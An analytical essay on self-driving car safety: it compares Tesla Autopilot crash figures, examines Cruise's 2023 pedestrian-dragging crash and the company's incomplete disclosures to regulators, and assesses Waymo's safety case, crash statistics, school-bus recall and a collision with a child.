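The two figures cover different kinds of crashes. According to NHTSA, Tesla mostly receives data on crashes in which an airbag or a similar device deployed, and airbags deploy in only 18 per cent of the crashes that US police record. If the national average covers all police-reported crashes, the comparable national figure would be about one airbag crash in 3.7 million miles, and Tesla's tenfold advantage would shrink to less than twofold. This correction is rough, because Tesla also counts crashes that set off only a seat-belt tensioner but misses some severe ones, for instance when the impact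 destroys the car's antenna or there is no mobile signal.

The remaining advantage may have little to do with Autopilot. Drivers use it largely on highways, where cars of all kinds crash less often per mile. Teslas are also newer than the average American car. And careful drivers take over when a road gets difficult, so some of the hardest miles count as manual driving. These differences don't show that Autopilot is more dangerous than an unaided driver, but a fair comparison would have to match roads, cars and types of crash, as researchers have tried to do for Waymo's driverless cars. Even if a fair comparison showed fewer crashes, Tesla would still have to explain why a driver could look away for ten seconds when better monitoring might have prevented it.

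### When supervision counts as a control

Some laws, including the EU's AI Act, require human oversight of high-risk systems. A person in the seat reduces the risk only if a failure leaves them enough time to notice it, understand it and act. Designers can check this on paper by listing the ways the system can fail and estimating the time available in each case. Uber's emergency design would have failed this check because it left the operator a fifth of a second after the alert.

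The person also has to be able to tell that something is wrong. Uber's tablet displayed the route and the car's movement, but the operator could not tell that the software had changed its classification of an object several times in three seconds. An early warning of this would have been more useful than an alarm at the end. But too many warnings would teach people to ignore them, so somebody has to test how many a driver can get before that happens.

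The driver's attention needs to be checked while the car is moving, using a method that tracks where the driver is looking and is hard to fool. A hand on the wheel is weak evidence of attention, and so is an unenforced rule against phones. The check also needs to trigger a response in time to prevent a crash. A week's suspension may improve a driver's habits, but it does not protect people in front of the car during the lapse.

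If the driver doesn't respond at all, the car needs a safeguard that works without one, such as emergency braking that stays on or a procedure for slowing down and stopping safely. Uber did the most damage here by removing both the factory braking and the second operator in the same programme, which left it relying on a single person. Fog can stop both the cameras and the driver from seeing the road, so it is better to keep the system from operating in those conditions.

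Finally, a provider can measure how well its supervisors perform. Airport security services do this by inserting false images of weapons into X-ray scans and recording how many the screeners find. A provider should not stage failures for unsuspecting drivers on public roads, but it can do so on a test track or in a simulator, with ordinary customers who have used the system for months, long enough to become complacent. The safety case should include the share of failures they catch. Without that figure, the provider should assume that drivers will sometimes be looking at their phones, and show that the car is acceptably safe when they are.

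## Cruise: what a company told its regulators after an injury

Cruise, a San Francisco company 79 per cent owned by General Motors (GM), began carrying passengers in cars with nobody in the driver's seat in September 2021 and began charging for the rides in June 2022. Contractors in Arizona could connect to a car's cameras and help when it had trouble, but nobody watched each car continuously. On 2 October 2023 one of the cars badly injured a pedestrian. Within three months Cruise had lost its California permit, its chief executive and nearly a quarter of its staff, largely because of what it left out when describing the crash.

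The fullest account is a report by the law firm Quinn Emanuel, which Cruise published on 25 January 2024 with a technical analysis by the engineering consultancy Exponent (Cruise 2024). The lawyers, who were working for Cruise and GM, collected more than 205,000 documents and interviewed 88 current and former employees and contractors, but no regulators. The legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith (2024) points out that the report quotes Cruise's internal discussions at length but includes nothing about GM's.

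### What the car did

At about 9:29 pm the robotaxi and a Nissan with a human driver had just set off side by side from a red light. A woman crossed the far side of the junction against a "Do Not Walk" signal. She passed through the robotaxi's lane and stopped in the Nissan's, where oncoming traffic blocked her way. The Nissan hit her without braking, threw her into the robotaxi's lane and fled. Exponent reconstructed the timing from the robotaxi's data:

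| Seconds from the robotaxi's impact | Event | Robotaxi's speed |
|---|---|---|
| −7.9 | The woman steps into the crosswalk | 5.5 mph, rising |
| −4.8 | The software's predicted paths for her and the Nissan cross | About 15 mph |
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits her | 17.6 mph |
| −0.78 | She lands in the robotaxi's lane, 21.5 feet ahead | 18.4 mph |
| −0.25 | The software commands braking and steering | 19.1 mph |
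| 0 | The robotaxi hits her, then runs over her | 18.6 mph |
| 1.78 | The robotaxi stops | 0 |
| 1.83 | It sets off again to pull over | Up to 7.7 mph |
| 5.8 | A mismatch in wheel speeds triggers a stop | Slowing |
| 8.8 | It comes to rest about 20 feet further on | 0 |

The software tracked the woman and the Nissan correctly until they collided. It checked whether either would enter the robotaxi's path, but not whether they would hit each other. After the Nissan hit her, the software recognised her only intermittently, and it finally braked because something was in the road ahead.

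Exponent concluded that a human driver would probably have hit the pedestrian too, and that the software might not have avoided her even if it had reacted to the Nissan's collision. But Exponent's own figures suggest that the software could have avoided her. Braking would have prevented contact if it had begun at least 0.78 seconds before the impact, so the software had about two seconds after the Nissan hit her to start braking. In *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (2024), Philip Koopman, a safety engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, also criticizes the robotaxi for gaining 8 mph while she was still crossing its lane, although California law requires drivers to take care and slow down for a pedestrian in a crosswalk.

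The worse error came after the impact. To work out which part of the car had hit something, the software used the last tracked position of the object. By then the woman was so close that the car's body hid most of her from the lidar, leaving only a raised leg, bent towards the next lane, in view. The software placed her beside the car and recorded a side impact. A frontal impact would have triggered an emergency stop and kept the car in place, but a side impact only made it pull over into the outermost lane.

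The robotaxi was already in the outermost lane, but its map had the lane's edge wrong, so the software did not accept the spot as a place to stop. The car drove on with the woman underneath. It could have continued for up to 100 feet, but it stopped after 20 because her body was obstructing the wheels and the software treated the difference in wheel speeds as a fault.

Engineers call the aim of such a manoeuvre a *minimal risk condition*, a stable stop that makes a further crash less likely. Leaving the traffic lane makes sense after a breakdown or a scrape, and San Francisco had complained loudly about robotaxis that blocked streets and fire engines. Koopman suspects those complaints influenced the design. But a car that has just hit a person should not move until somebody knows where that person is. Remote staff connected within five seconds of the impact, but the car had waited only a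 twentieth of a second before setting off. Exponent accepted that an attentive human driver would have investigated before driving on. It found no broken part and no software fault in the narrow sense; as in Tempe, the engineers had not designed for the situation their car met.

### The first night

Contractors were the first people who could have known about the dragging. According to notes from an internal review, one remote operator saw the woman land on the hood and heard the bumps, and another saw the car already pulling over. A contractor at the scene photographed a trail of blood. The remote centre nevertheless described the event as a minor collision, and Cruise classified it that way until 11:31 pm. Nobody at Cruise appears to have interviewed the remote operators until 10 October. The company had a playbook for major incidents, but staff dropped it as "too manually intensive". A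 bystander called the emergency services, and Koopman found no sign that anyone at Cruise did.

The staff who gathered in an online "war room" were mostly worried about the news. Early stories blamed the robotaxi and left out the Nissan, as did the fire department's statement. Cruise had a 14-second clip that proved the Nissan had hit her first, but it ended before the dragging. "We are under siege," wrote the vice-president for government affairs. Cruise later counted 165 pieces of press coverage, its highest spike for any incident. Kyle Vogt, the chief executive, joined just before midnight and, according to interviewees, insisted on approving every video and press statement himself. At 12:16 am the communications team drafted a line for reporters, which it believed at the time, saying that the car "came to a complete stop immediately after impacting the struck pedestrian".

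A 45-second, nine-camera video that showed the dragging was ready at 2:14 am, but Cruise's system alerted nobody until 6:28. In the meantime, Matt Wood, the director of systems integrity, worked out from the remote centre's data that the car had moved on by one or two car lengths. He posted this at 3:45 am in a channel with 77 colleagues, and more than 100 people discussed it at a crisis meeting at 6 am.

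At 6:45 am the senior leaders considered correcting the press statement but decided against it. One interviewee remembered them reasoning that Cruise would lose credibility if it edited a statement it had already agreed on. Another employee described the leaders as leaning towards not sharing "unless we're backed into a corner". Communications staff therefore kept giving reporters the "complete stop" line into the afternoon, although senior members of the team knew by then that it was false. ABC News and other outlets published it. Two days later, a Forbes reporter asked about the dragging, and Cruise declined to add anything.

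### What each authority learned

Cruise began contacting officials about three hours after the crash, and on 3 October it briefed most of them:

| Audience | What Cruise showed or told them on 3 October | When they received or saw the full video |
|---|---|---|
| Reporters | A clip that ended at the impact, and the "complete stop" line | Cruise never showed it to them |
| Mayor's office | The full video, with connection problems | Unclear how much played |
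| NHTSA, the federal regulator | A video that froze; nothing about the dragging | That afternoon |
| California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) and highway patrol | Disputed; nothing explicit about the dragging | 13 October |
| California Public Utilities Commission | A phone call that left out the dragging | 19 October |
| City transport, police and fire departments | The full video, several times; Cruise confirmed the movement when asked | That afternoon |

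Staff relied on a routine from earlier incidents, in which they played the video and waited for questions. Several used the phrase "The video speaks for itself". Notes from the meeting to prepare for NHTSA record the deputy general counsel's view of the dragging as "Biggest issue candidly". The team expected questions and drafted an answer, but planned to give it only if somebody asked.

Then Wood's home internet connection faltered. Two participants said he also paused the video after the impact to take questions and forgot to restart it. When the discussion turned to the woman trapped under the car, someone, probably Wood, said that the last thing you would want to do is move. The speaker seems to have meant the period after the final stop, when rescuers wanted the car kept still, but nobody in the meeting added that the car had already moved.

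Cruise and the DMV disagree about which video Wood played at their meeting. Most of the Cruise staff who attended remembered seeing the full video, but one employee agreed with the DMV that Wood had not played the full version. A search of Wood's computer did not resolve the question. The chief legal officer attended in person and later told the lawyers that he had not yet heard about the dragging.

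The connection held during the meeting with the city departments, and the video played. Officials asked whether the car had moved with the woman underneath, and Cruise said yes. Two of the four Cruise employees present had not seen the full video before, and one compared the car's second movement to a "jolt of lightning". Cruise could have stated in one sentence at every meeting that the car had moved with the woman underneath, instead of relying on the video to play and officials to be watching.

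A bad connection can't explain why the first two written reports left out the dragging. NHTSA required a description of events before, during and after the crash. A paralegal who had not heard about the dragging drafted the first report, which was due within a day. Cruise's rules required the deputy general counsel and the communications director to approve it, and Koopman points to messages in which both did. In the ten-day report, Cruise stated that there were no updates. It first included the dragging in the 30-day report, after GM had pressed it to do so.

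### Whether Cruise meant to deceive

Quinn Emanuel attributed the failure to poor leadership, bad judgement, weak coordination, an "us versus them" attitude towards regulators and a misunderstanding of a regulated company's obligations to them. Leaders were "fixated" on correcting the story about the Nissan, and nobody took charge of giving every authority the same facts. The firm found that the evidence did not establish an intent to mislead regulators. Its best argument is that Cruise sent NHTSA the full video within hours and discussed the dragging with city officials, who could easily have told the state. The DMV did learn of the dragging from another agency.

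Some of their own evidence is less favorable to Cruise. One interviewee recalled that a colleague was relieved the DMV had not noticed, and said something like "we dodged a bullet". In November 2024 Cruise admitted to a federal charge of providing a false record with intent to impede, obstruct or influence an investigation, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*. Companies make such admissions partly to avoid a trial, so this one is not the same as a court's finding, but it is hard to reconcile with a series of innocent mistakes. Cruise's statements to the press are easier to judge, because the company kept repeating one after its leaders knew it was untrue.

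The software engineer Dan Luu, who published detailed notes on the report, considers Cruise's conduct normal for a technology company and probably more open than that of most large ones. If he is right, Cruise's staff brought habits from working on products that do not physically injure people.

### Three more weeks of driving

Cruise's silence also directly affected safety. At 12:40 pm on 3 October, engineering and safety staff asked whether to ground the fleet until they had a fix. Vogt and the chief operating officer refused. They cited the cars' overall record, and Vogt called the crash an "edge case".

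This was the first pedestrian injury in more than five million miles, a respectable record, but one that measured only how often Cruise cars injured pedestrians. The staff were asking how badly a car could injure someone, because any car with that software could drag the next person it ran over. The fleet kept driving for another three weeks, and regulators who did not know about the dragging had little reason to stop it.

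The consequences then arrived over 14 months:

| Date | Consequence |
|---|---|
| 16 October 2023 | NHTSA opens an investigation of Cruise cars and pedestrians |
| 24 October 2023 | The DMV suspends Cruise's driverless permits |
| 26 October 2023 | Cruise pauses its driverless fleet in every city |
| 7 November 2023 | NHTSA publishes the recall of 950 vehicles |
| 14 December 2023 | Cruise announces that it is cutting 24 per cent of its workforce |
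| June 2024 | Cruise agrees to pay $112,500 in the utilities commission's case |
| September 2024 | NHTSA imposes a $1.5 million penalty by consent order |
| November 2024 | Cruise accepts a $500,000 criminal fine and a three-year deferred prosecution agreement |
| December 2024 | GM stops funding Cruise's robotaxis |

Cruise conceded in its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report* that the car's response after a collision could increase the risk of injury. The remedy was a software update that Cruise said would have kept the car still on 2 October. The utilities commission had accused Cruise of withholding information for 15 days, and Cruise had first offered $75,000 to settle. Under the consent order with NHTSA, Cruise reviewed its earlier crash reports and amended four of them. Prosecutors can revive the charge if Cruise breaks the terms of its deferred prosecution agreement, which include a safety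 compliance programme and annual reports.

Eleven employees with some part in the briefings left, and Vogt resigned. GM replaced nearly all of Cruise's management, as Fortune (2024) reported.

### Concealment, cost and competition

Koopman argues that Cruise had to shut down its operations mainly because it failed to disclose the dragging, and less because of the crash itself. The timing supports him, since the DMV's director was due at Cruise's offices the morning after the crash to discuss a larger fleet, and the department suspended the permits only after three weeks of growing anger about the video. A highway patrol official told Cruise that his colleagues felt "punked".

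However, the DMV gave two grounds for the suspension, and the first, the car's behaviour, would have stood even if Cruise had been candid from the start. Candour would probably have led to a shorter suspension, perhaps a voluntary pause while engineers installed the update, but I would not count on it having prevented a suspension altogether.

Why the company closed is a separate question. GM had put more than $10 billion into Cruise between buying it in 2016 and withdrawing in December 2024. It cited the time and money needed to expand the service and an increasingly competitive market. GM's chief executive, Mary Barra, was already cutting spending on Cruise sharply by January 2024 to contain losses, according to Fortune (2024). Ford and Volkswagen had closed their own joint venture, Argo AI, in 2022 without any comparable scandal. The three penalties in the table total about $2.1 million,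 a tiny fraction of what GM had spent.

But a company that closes a venture would rather blame the market than its own conduct, and the two explanations overlap. Before the crash, Barra had presented self-driving technology as a major part of GM's plan to double its revenue. Afterward, Cruise kept paying engineers while it had no driverless passengers, and competitors such as Waymo kept expanding. The concealment led to the departure of Cruise's leaders and probably accounted for much of the time its cars were off the road, but it does not explain why robotaxis were so expensive to develop. Most likely, it exhausted the patience of GM, which was already losing a great deal of money on Cruise.

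### Controls for the day after

The easiest control would have been a duty to report the worst known fact first. Cruise would have had to tell each regulator, before playing any video, that the car had stopped and then driven 20 feet with the woman underneath. A deadline alone does not ensure this. Cruise met NHTSA's one-day deadline with a report that left out the dragging, and the same could happen under the reporting deadlines in the EU's AI Act.

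Companies object, understandably, that early facts are often wrong and that plaintiffs can use an admission in court. A company can easily address the first objection by labeling the facts as preliminary and correcting them later, and Cruise's team had prepared wording of that kind for NHTSA. The second objection is stronger, but a regulator can usually obtain the evidence anyway, and the criminal charge against Cruise concerned the incomplete report, not the crash.

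A company should also have investigators, separate from its communications staff, whose job is to find the worst fact. At Cruise, a small team could have called the remote operators and the contractor at the scene within the hour. Press officers would work from the investigators' account, which they could not edit, and would have to correct their statements when it changed. Koopman recommends scripted handovers between remote staff and the incident team, a log of what each side passes on, and a rule that remote staff alert the emergency services whenever they suspect an injury.

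Quinn Emanuel instead proposed a regulatory team of lawyers, engineers, and safety, government affairs and communications staff, which would report to the chief executive under the board's oversight. That would help with coordination, but it would again involve communications staff in dealings with regulators, and at Cruise the chief executive was the one who wanted to approve the video clips. The firm's stronger recommendation was to require a chief safety officer or senior engineer, together with a regulatory lawyer, to approve every accident report before Cruise filed it.

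That safety officer also needs direct access to the board. When Vogt refused to ground the fleet, the staff who had raised the question had no obvious way to appeal. A board might have sided with him, since directors have money at stake too. But pressure from outside Cruise's management did work once, when GM urged Cruise to put the dragging in the 30-day report and Cruise did, although one of its lawyers thought it unnecessary. By then a month had passed. A board can take days to meet, so the safety officer would need the authority to ground the cars until it does.

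## Waymo: evidence that a driverless car is safe enough to release

Waymo, the self-driving unit of Google's parent company Alphabet, opened its driverless taxi service to the public in Phoenix in 2020 and has since added San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver, according to Waymo's safety page. Unlike its competitors, Waymo publishes its driverless mileage voluntarily, so its record is the best available test of how much evidence a driverless car needs before release and what that evidence can fail to show.

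### What a safety case contains

A safety case starts from a single claim. Waymo's is that its system poses no unreasonable risk. Nobody can test that directly, so engineers break it down into narrower claims until each one is small enough to support with evidence. Every step relies on assumptions, and a careful author also lists the findings that would overturn the argument, which engineers call *defeaters*. This is one branch of an imaginary case:

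| Part | Example |
|---|---|
| Top claim | The robotaxi poses no unreasonable risk on the streets of Austin |
| Sub-claim | It does not endanger children getting on or off a school bus |
| Narrower claim | It stops for a bus with flashing red lights and stays there until they go off |
| Evidence | Simulated encounters, trials with real buses in a car park, records from the road |
| Assumptions | The trials cover the buses and road layouts found in Austin; the cars run the version that engineers tested |
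| Defeaters | A car drives off while the lights are flashing; a new release changes how the car predicts what a bus will do |

A reviewer has to check how the evidence and claims are linked, as well as the evidence itself. A thousand simulated encounters support the narrower claim only if the simulated buses behave like real ones. Even if the narrower claim is true, the sub-claim above it can be false, because a child may run out before the bus driver switches on the lights.

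UL 4600, a voluntary standard that the American standards body UL first published in 2020, sets out what a safety case for a vehicle without a human supervisor should cover. Koopman, who analysed the Cruise crash, was its principal author. Much of it lists hazards and topics, and the developer must address each one or explain why it doesn't apply. UL 4600 also calls for an independent assessor, and for measurements after release that would reveal a false claim in the safety case. It doesn't set a maximum crash rate, so the company still decides how safe the car must be.

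Waymo sorts hazards into three layers (the vehicle's architecture, its driving behaviour and the operations around it) and sets acceptance criteria for each. *Expanding the Classical V-Model for the Development of Complex Systems Incorporating AI* (2025) describes safety at release as a prediction that Waymo considers acceptable, and experience on the road should then build confidence in that prediction. Waymo also assesses the credibility of the safety case, including whether the evidence justifies how heavily the argument relies on it.

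One of these criteria concerns emergencies. *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (2022) compares the software with a model of a driver who is sober and already looking at the danger. The software must do about as well as this model, or better, in each group of scenarios and for each group of road users. This is a demanding standard because many human crashes involve a driver who was drunk or looking elsewhere. But the result depends on which scenarios the engineers choose and how they group them, as the paper acknowledges. The test also doesn't measure how the software handles hazards that nobody thought of.

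### Who approves a release

Waymo assesses each new software version against its approval guidelines before releasing it. After release, Waymo monitors whether the cars still meet the measures used to approve it, according to *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020). Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), a filing about school buses, describes how two internal bodies acted on software already in use. The Field Safety Committee ordered an urgent fix, and the Safety Board later decided on a recall. The filing does not name their members or say whether a safety officer alone could block a release.

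Both bodies are part of the company that earns the fares. In the United States, no federal agency approves self-driving software before release, although states such as California issue operating permits and NHTSA can act once a defect appears. *Operationalization of Scenario-Based Safety Assessment of Automated Driving Systems* (2025) explains that under European type approval, the manufacturer first decides that its system is ready, then submits the safety case to an authority, which decides whether the system may go on public roads. The authority relies on a case that the manufacturer wrote, but it can refuse approval.

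The people who decide whether a driverless car is safe enough to release have no agreed numerical threshold to apply. *In the Driver's Seat* (2026), an interview study across several companies, found that they weigh test results, benchmarks and engineering judgement together. They can also choose alternatives to full release, such as a smaller operating area or more testing.

### How many miles it takes to compare deaths

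The obvious test is whether a driverless car kills fewer people per mile than human drivers do. In the United States, about 1.26 people died for every 100 million miles driven in 2023. *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) puts the rate since 2014 between 1.1 and 1.4.

If a fleet's true death rate is *r* per mile, the chance that it drives *m* miles without a death is e^(−rm). To rule out a rate as high as *r* with 95 per cent confidence, that chance has to be 5 per cent or less, so *rm* must be at least 3 (2.996, the natural logarithm of 20). This is the *rule of three*, which says that after *n* trials with no event, the rate is probably below 3/*n*. To rule out a rate as high as the human one, the fleet would have to drive 3 divided by the human rate, or 238 million miles, without a death. The distance would be 214 million miles if the human rate were 1.4 deaths per 100 million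 miles, and 273 million if it were 1.1.

The requirement rises with every death:

| Deaths so far | Miles needed to show a rate no worse than 1.26 per 100 million |
|---|---|
| 0 | 238 million |
| 1 | 376 million |
| 2 | 500 million |

Waymo has passed the figure in the top row, but its cars have been in fatal crashes. In January 2025, a speeding car in San Francisco hit a line of stopped vehicles that included an empty Waymo, and a person in another car died. Few people would blame the Waymo, but a fair comparison would count this death because the human rate also includes deaths that the surviving driver could not have prevented. Waymo accepts that it has not yet driven enough miles for a meaningful comparison of deaths.

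A fleet that is safer than human drivers can also fail the zero-death test. A fleet half as deadly as human drivers would average 1.5 deaths in 238 million miles, so it would have only a 22 per cent chance of passing.

The calculation also treats the fleet as one unchanging driver, although Waymo keeps replacing the software. Quartz (2026) reported that the fleet had covered over 220 million miles by March 2026, so it added about 50 million in the next three months. At that pace, 238 million miles take about 14 months, and the software will change before the test ends. A company about to launch its first driverless car has no such miles.

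### What injury crashes and simulation assume

Companies therefore count injuries. On the streets where Waymo operates, human drivers are in about 3.77 injury crashes per million miles, roughly 300 times the national death rate, so a difference between Waymo's cars and human drivers shows up after a few million miles instead of a few hundred million. Any conclusion about deaths then depends on the assumption that deaths fall roughly in proportion to injuries, which may not hold for a machine that makes different mistakes from people. The Cruise car that drove on with a woman underneath it had a fault that would seldom cause a crash but could make one much worse.

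Simulation can produce evidence before anyone is at risk. Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes between human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, and replaced one of the drivers with its software. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had initiated it, and 82 per cent when it replaced the driver who had to respond. These results are good evidence of safety only if simulated road users behave like real ones, which engineers can partly check on a test track. The software's future fatal crashes must also resemble those of people, because reconstructing human crashes doesn't reveal errors that only the software would make.

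### Waymo's crash record

Waymo compares its crashes, whoever was at fault, with the number that average human drivers would have had over the same 271.3 million miles:

| Crash outcome | Waymo | Human benchmark | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% | 85–99% |
| Any injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% | 79–85% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% | 77–85% |

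The counts are calculated from the percentages and differences that Waymo publishes. The intervals come from an exact Poisson calculation on those counts, with the human benchmark treated as known. They account only for chance, and a poorly chosen benchmark could shift the results by more than chance would.

Waymo built the benchmark from police crash records and mileage in the areas where it operates. It left out freeways and gave more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most. It also raised the human rate for injury crashes, because NHTSA estimates that 32 per cent of them are not reported to the police.

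The reductions vary a lot by type of crash. Waymo had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, against 404 for the benchmark, and 7 with pedestrians, against 93. The reduction is much smaller for rear-end crashes, at 88 against 169. In most of those, the robotaxi is probably the car in front. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) studied federal crash reports from all US operators and found that, in the more serious rear-end crashes, the driverless car struck another vehicle about once for every eight times it was struck. For human drivers the ratio is one to one. A driverless car could cause some of these crashes by braking abruptly and still be counted as the struck vehicle, though Jang found no sign of that in the data on how the cars were moving at impact.

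### Objections to the comparison

Waymo's staff wrote the main studies behind these figures, so it matters whether outsiders reach similar results. In July 2026 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) published its own analysis, which covers about 50 million driverless miles up to 2024. According to IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), the researchers removed duplicate reports and counted only crashes that a reasonable person would report to the police. Waymo had 68 per cent fewer of these crashes than human drivers and 81 per cent fewer injury crashes, very close to the company's own figure of 82 per cent. The results differed by city, from 76 per cent fewer reportable crashes in Phoenix to 35 per cent fewer in San Francisco and 4 per cent more in Austin, where the sample was small.

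The institute still relied on crash reports written by the operators. Jang found that the narratives in these reports leave out relevant facts. In 512 crashes the operator named a police agency elsewhere on the form, but in at least 237 of them it left the police out of the narrative. Waymo answers that it must report every crash with an injury or an airbag deployment, that NHTSA can penalise omissions, and that anyone can download the data and repeat the calculation. These are good safeguards for counting crashes, but they help less in working out who or what caused a crash.

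Critics also question the benchmark. Without the adjustment for unreported injuries, the human figure would fall from 1,024 to about 696, and Waymo's advantage from 82 to 74 per cent. The average driver is also an easy standard to beat, since the average includes drunk drivers and old cars. Waymo replies that its cars replace the average driver, and that nobody knows how many miles sober, attentive people drive. It also cites a study of insurance claims over 25 million miles. Waymo had 92 per cent fewer injury claims than drivers in general and 90 per cent fewer than drivers of recent models, so the age of the cars, at least, explains little of the gap.

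Empty robotaxis are a more awkward problem, because a car on its way to collect a passenger has nobody inside to injure. Jang found that about half of driverless crashes involved an empty car. Of the more serious driverless crashes, 28 per cent injured somebody, compared with 44 per cent of those in which the car was occupied. If Waymo's injury count rose in the same proportion, it would be about 285, still 72 per cent below the benchmark. This is a rough correction, because Jang's sample includes other companies and earlier years. Waymo replies, persuasively, that airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside, and that its reduction in airbag crashes is also 82 per cent.

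So the advantage remains after each of these corrections, and it is large enough to satisfy people who want machines to be much safer than human drivers. It applies to mapped city streets without much snow. The data can't rule out a rare disaster, because three serious crashes are too few to reveal a fault that would kill several people once in a billion miles. If such a fault were in a software release, every car running that release would have it.

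### School buses in Atlanta and Austin

American drivers must stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and its stop arm out, because children may be crossing. In September 2025 a television station in Atlanta broadcast video of a Waymo driving around such a bus. In response, NHTSA opened an investigation on 17 October, according to WBHM's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses*.

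By 20 November, the Austin school district had counted 19 violations since the start of the school year. In one, according to The Robot Report, a Waymo drove past moments after a student had crossed in front of it, while the student was still in the road. The district could count the violations because it had put cameras on all 519 of its buses in 2024.

Waymo traced the behaviour to a release dated 20 August, which it deployed widely in mid-September. The software had long contained a feature to keep the car from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. The new release changed how the software predicted what other road users would do. A car would now stop for a school bus, calculate that it was in the bus's way, and drive on while the bus's lights were still flashing. This failure is the last defeater in the table for the imaginary safety case above.

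Waymo's monitoring recorded the first known event on 22 September. Engineers found the cause in October, and the Field Safety Committee ordered the fix on 30 October. Waymo installed it between 5 and 17 November, 44 to 56 days after the first known event. On 2 December the Safety Board decided to recall the software in 3,067 vehicles, and Waymo filed the recall on 10 December. It knew of 12 citations and no collisions.

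None of these events appears in Waymo's crash comparison, because nobody was hit. Federal reporting rules cover crashes, not near misses such as a robotaxi passing a stopped bus without touching anyone. The public learned of the problem from a television station and the cameras on the buses. A district without cameras might not have noticed it. UL 4600's measurements after release could catch this kind of failure if the company counts violations as well as crashes.

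### Whether the fix worked

Waymo told the Austin district on 5 November that the updates were in place. The district recorded five more violations by 20 November and demanded that Waymo keep its cars off the road from 5:20 to 9:30 am and from 3 to 7 pm until it could guarantee that they would obey the law. Waymo refused to suspend service and said, when it announced the recall, that it considered its fixes sufficient, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025).

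In early December the district lent Waymo seven buses and a car park for a four-hour test, and Waymo brought two cars. The district's transport director told School Transportation News that two or three more violations followed (*Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*). By mid-January the district's total was 24 violations.

The NTSB's preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), describes one of the later cases. On 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo was the first vehicle to stop for a bus that was picking up students in Austin. The car then sent a query to a remote worker in Michigan about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The worker answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Five human drivers also passed the bus.

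This time the car did stop, then moved off because of a person's mistake, so the November fix may have corrected the original defect without removing the hazard. Waymo cites an independent audit that found its remote assistance in line with industry practice, but good procedures don't prevent every wrong answer. The car should have had a safeguard against this mistake, such as a rule that it must stay stopped until a second worker agrees or the bus leaves.

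On 6 November 2026 NHTSA opened a recall query covering 2,895 Waymo vehicles to assess whether a recall had worked. Most of the school bus incidents it had identified came after Waymo said the fix was complete (Reuters, *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations*, Claims Journal, 2026). NHTSA will examine the remedy and the causes of the later incidents. Waymo says it has received no school bus citations since March (St-Pierre, *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions*, 2026).

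The fact that most of the incidents NHTSA counted came after the fix doesn't by itself show that the fix failed, because the two periods differ in length. The faulty release was in wide use for about nine weeks before Waymo finished installing the fix. If NHTSA's count runs to November 2026, it includes about 36 school weeks after that. The weekly rate would then have fallen by three-quarters if half the incidents came after the fix, but not at all if four-fifths did. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026) notes that NHTSA is keeping the total confidential, so outsiders can't tell which of these is closer to the actual split. At most ten of the 24 violations that Austin had counted by mid-January came after 5 November, so NHTSA must also be relying on later incidents or on other sources.

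Showing that a fix works takes the same arithmetic as comparing deaths, but with bus encounters instead of miles. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the faulty software drove off in one of every 200 encounters. To show that the new version fails less than once in 2,000, Waymo would need 6,000 encounters without a failure. A four-hour test can't provide that many. Even 300 encounters without a failure would only show a failure rate below one in 100, which was already true of the faulty software.

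Waymo's cars meet school buses every school day and record what happens, so the company should be able to count the encounters. It could publish that count for each software release, along with how many times a car drove off and why. A regulator could then close the recall when the failure rate fell below an agreed limit, whatever caused the failures.

### A child in Santa Monica

On 23 January 2026 a Waymo hit a nine-year-old girl near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. She had got out of a car in a queue and run into the road between it and the large SUV in front. The empty Waymo was travelling at 17 mph and braked before it hit her, according to the NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026). She reported minor injuries and walked to the kerb. The car stopped almost immediately and stayed there while a remote worker called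 the emergency services, which was a much better response than Cruise's.

Waymo says the car had slowed to under 6 mph when it hit the child, according to KQED's *Waymo Under Federal Investigation After Robotaxi Strikes Child Outside Elementary School*. If so, braking had removed about seven-eighths of the car's kinetic energy, and a distracted driver could have injured her far more seriously.

The investigators are also asking whether 17 mph was too fast. The limit at that point was 25 mph, but the car was only about 40 feet beyond a stretch with a limit of 15. NHTSA's *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026) covers whether the car showed appropriate caution near a school at drop-off time, with children, a crossing guard and double-parked vehicles nearby. A difference of 2 mph can matter because stopping distance rises with the square of speed. In the distance it took to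 slow from 17 to 6 mph, the car could have stopped completely from 15, although the girl might still have run into it.

A careful person might have slowed down before any child appeared. A comparison with an attentive driver's reactions would not account for this if the simulated driver also started at 17 mph. The NTSB's preliminary account, from March 2026, gives no probable cause.

### What a good average excuses

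Waymo had a serious argument for refusing to suspend service during school hours. In Austin its cars have 0.52 injury crashes per million miles, compared with 3.25 for the human benchmark, so switching its passengers to average human drivers would have added about 2.7 injury crashes per million miles. Human drivers in Austin also pass stopped school buses more than 7,000 times a year, and the Safety Board considered the rate of such violations before it decided on the recall. A regulator that grounded the whole fleet over every defect could easily cause more injuries than it prevented.

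But that only justifies keeping the cars on the road, not leaving a known hazard in them, because safer intersections elsewhere in the city do little to protect a child beside a school bus. *Collision Avoidance Testing* makes a similar point about Waymo's own criteria: averages help to judge the overall risk, but the company also has to ensure that no single scenario contributes unreasonably to it.

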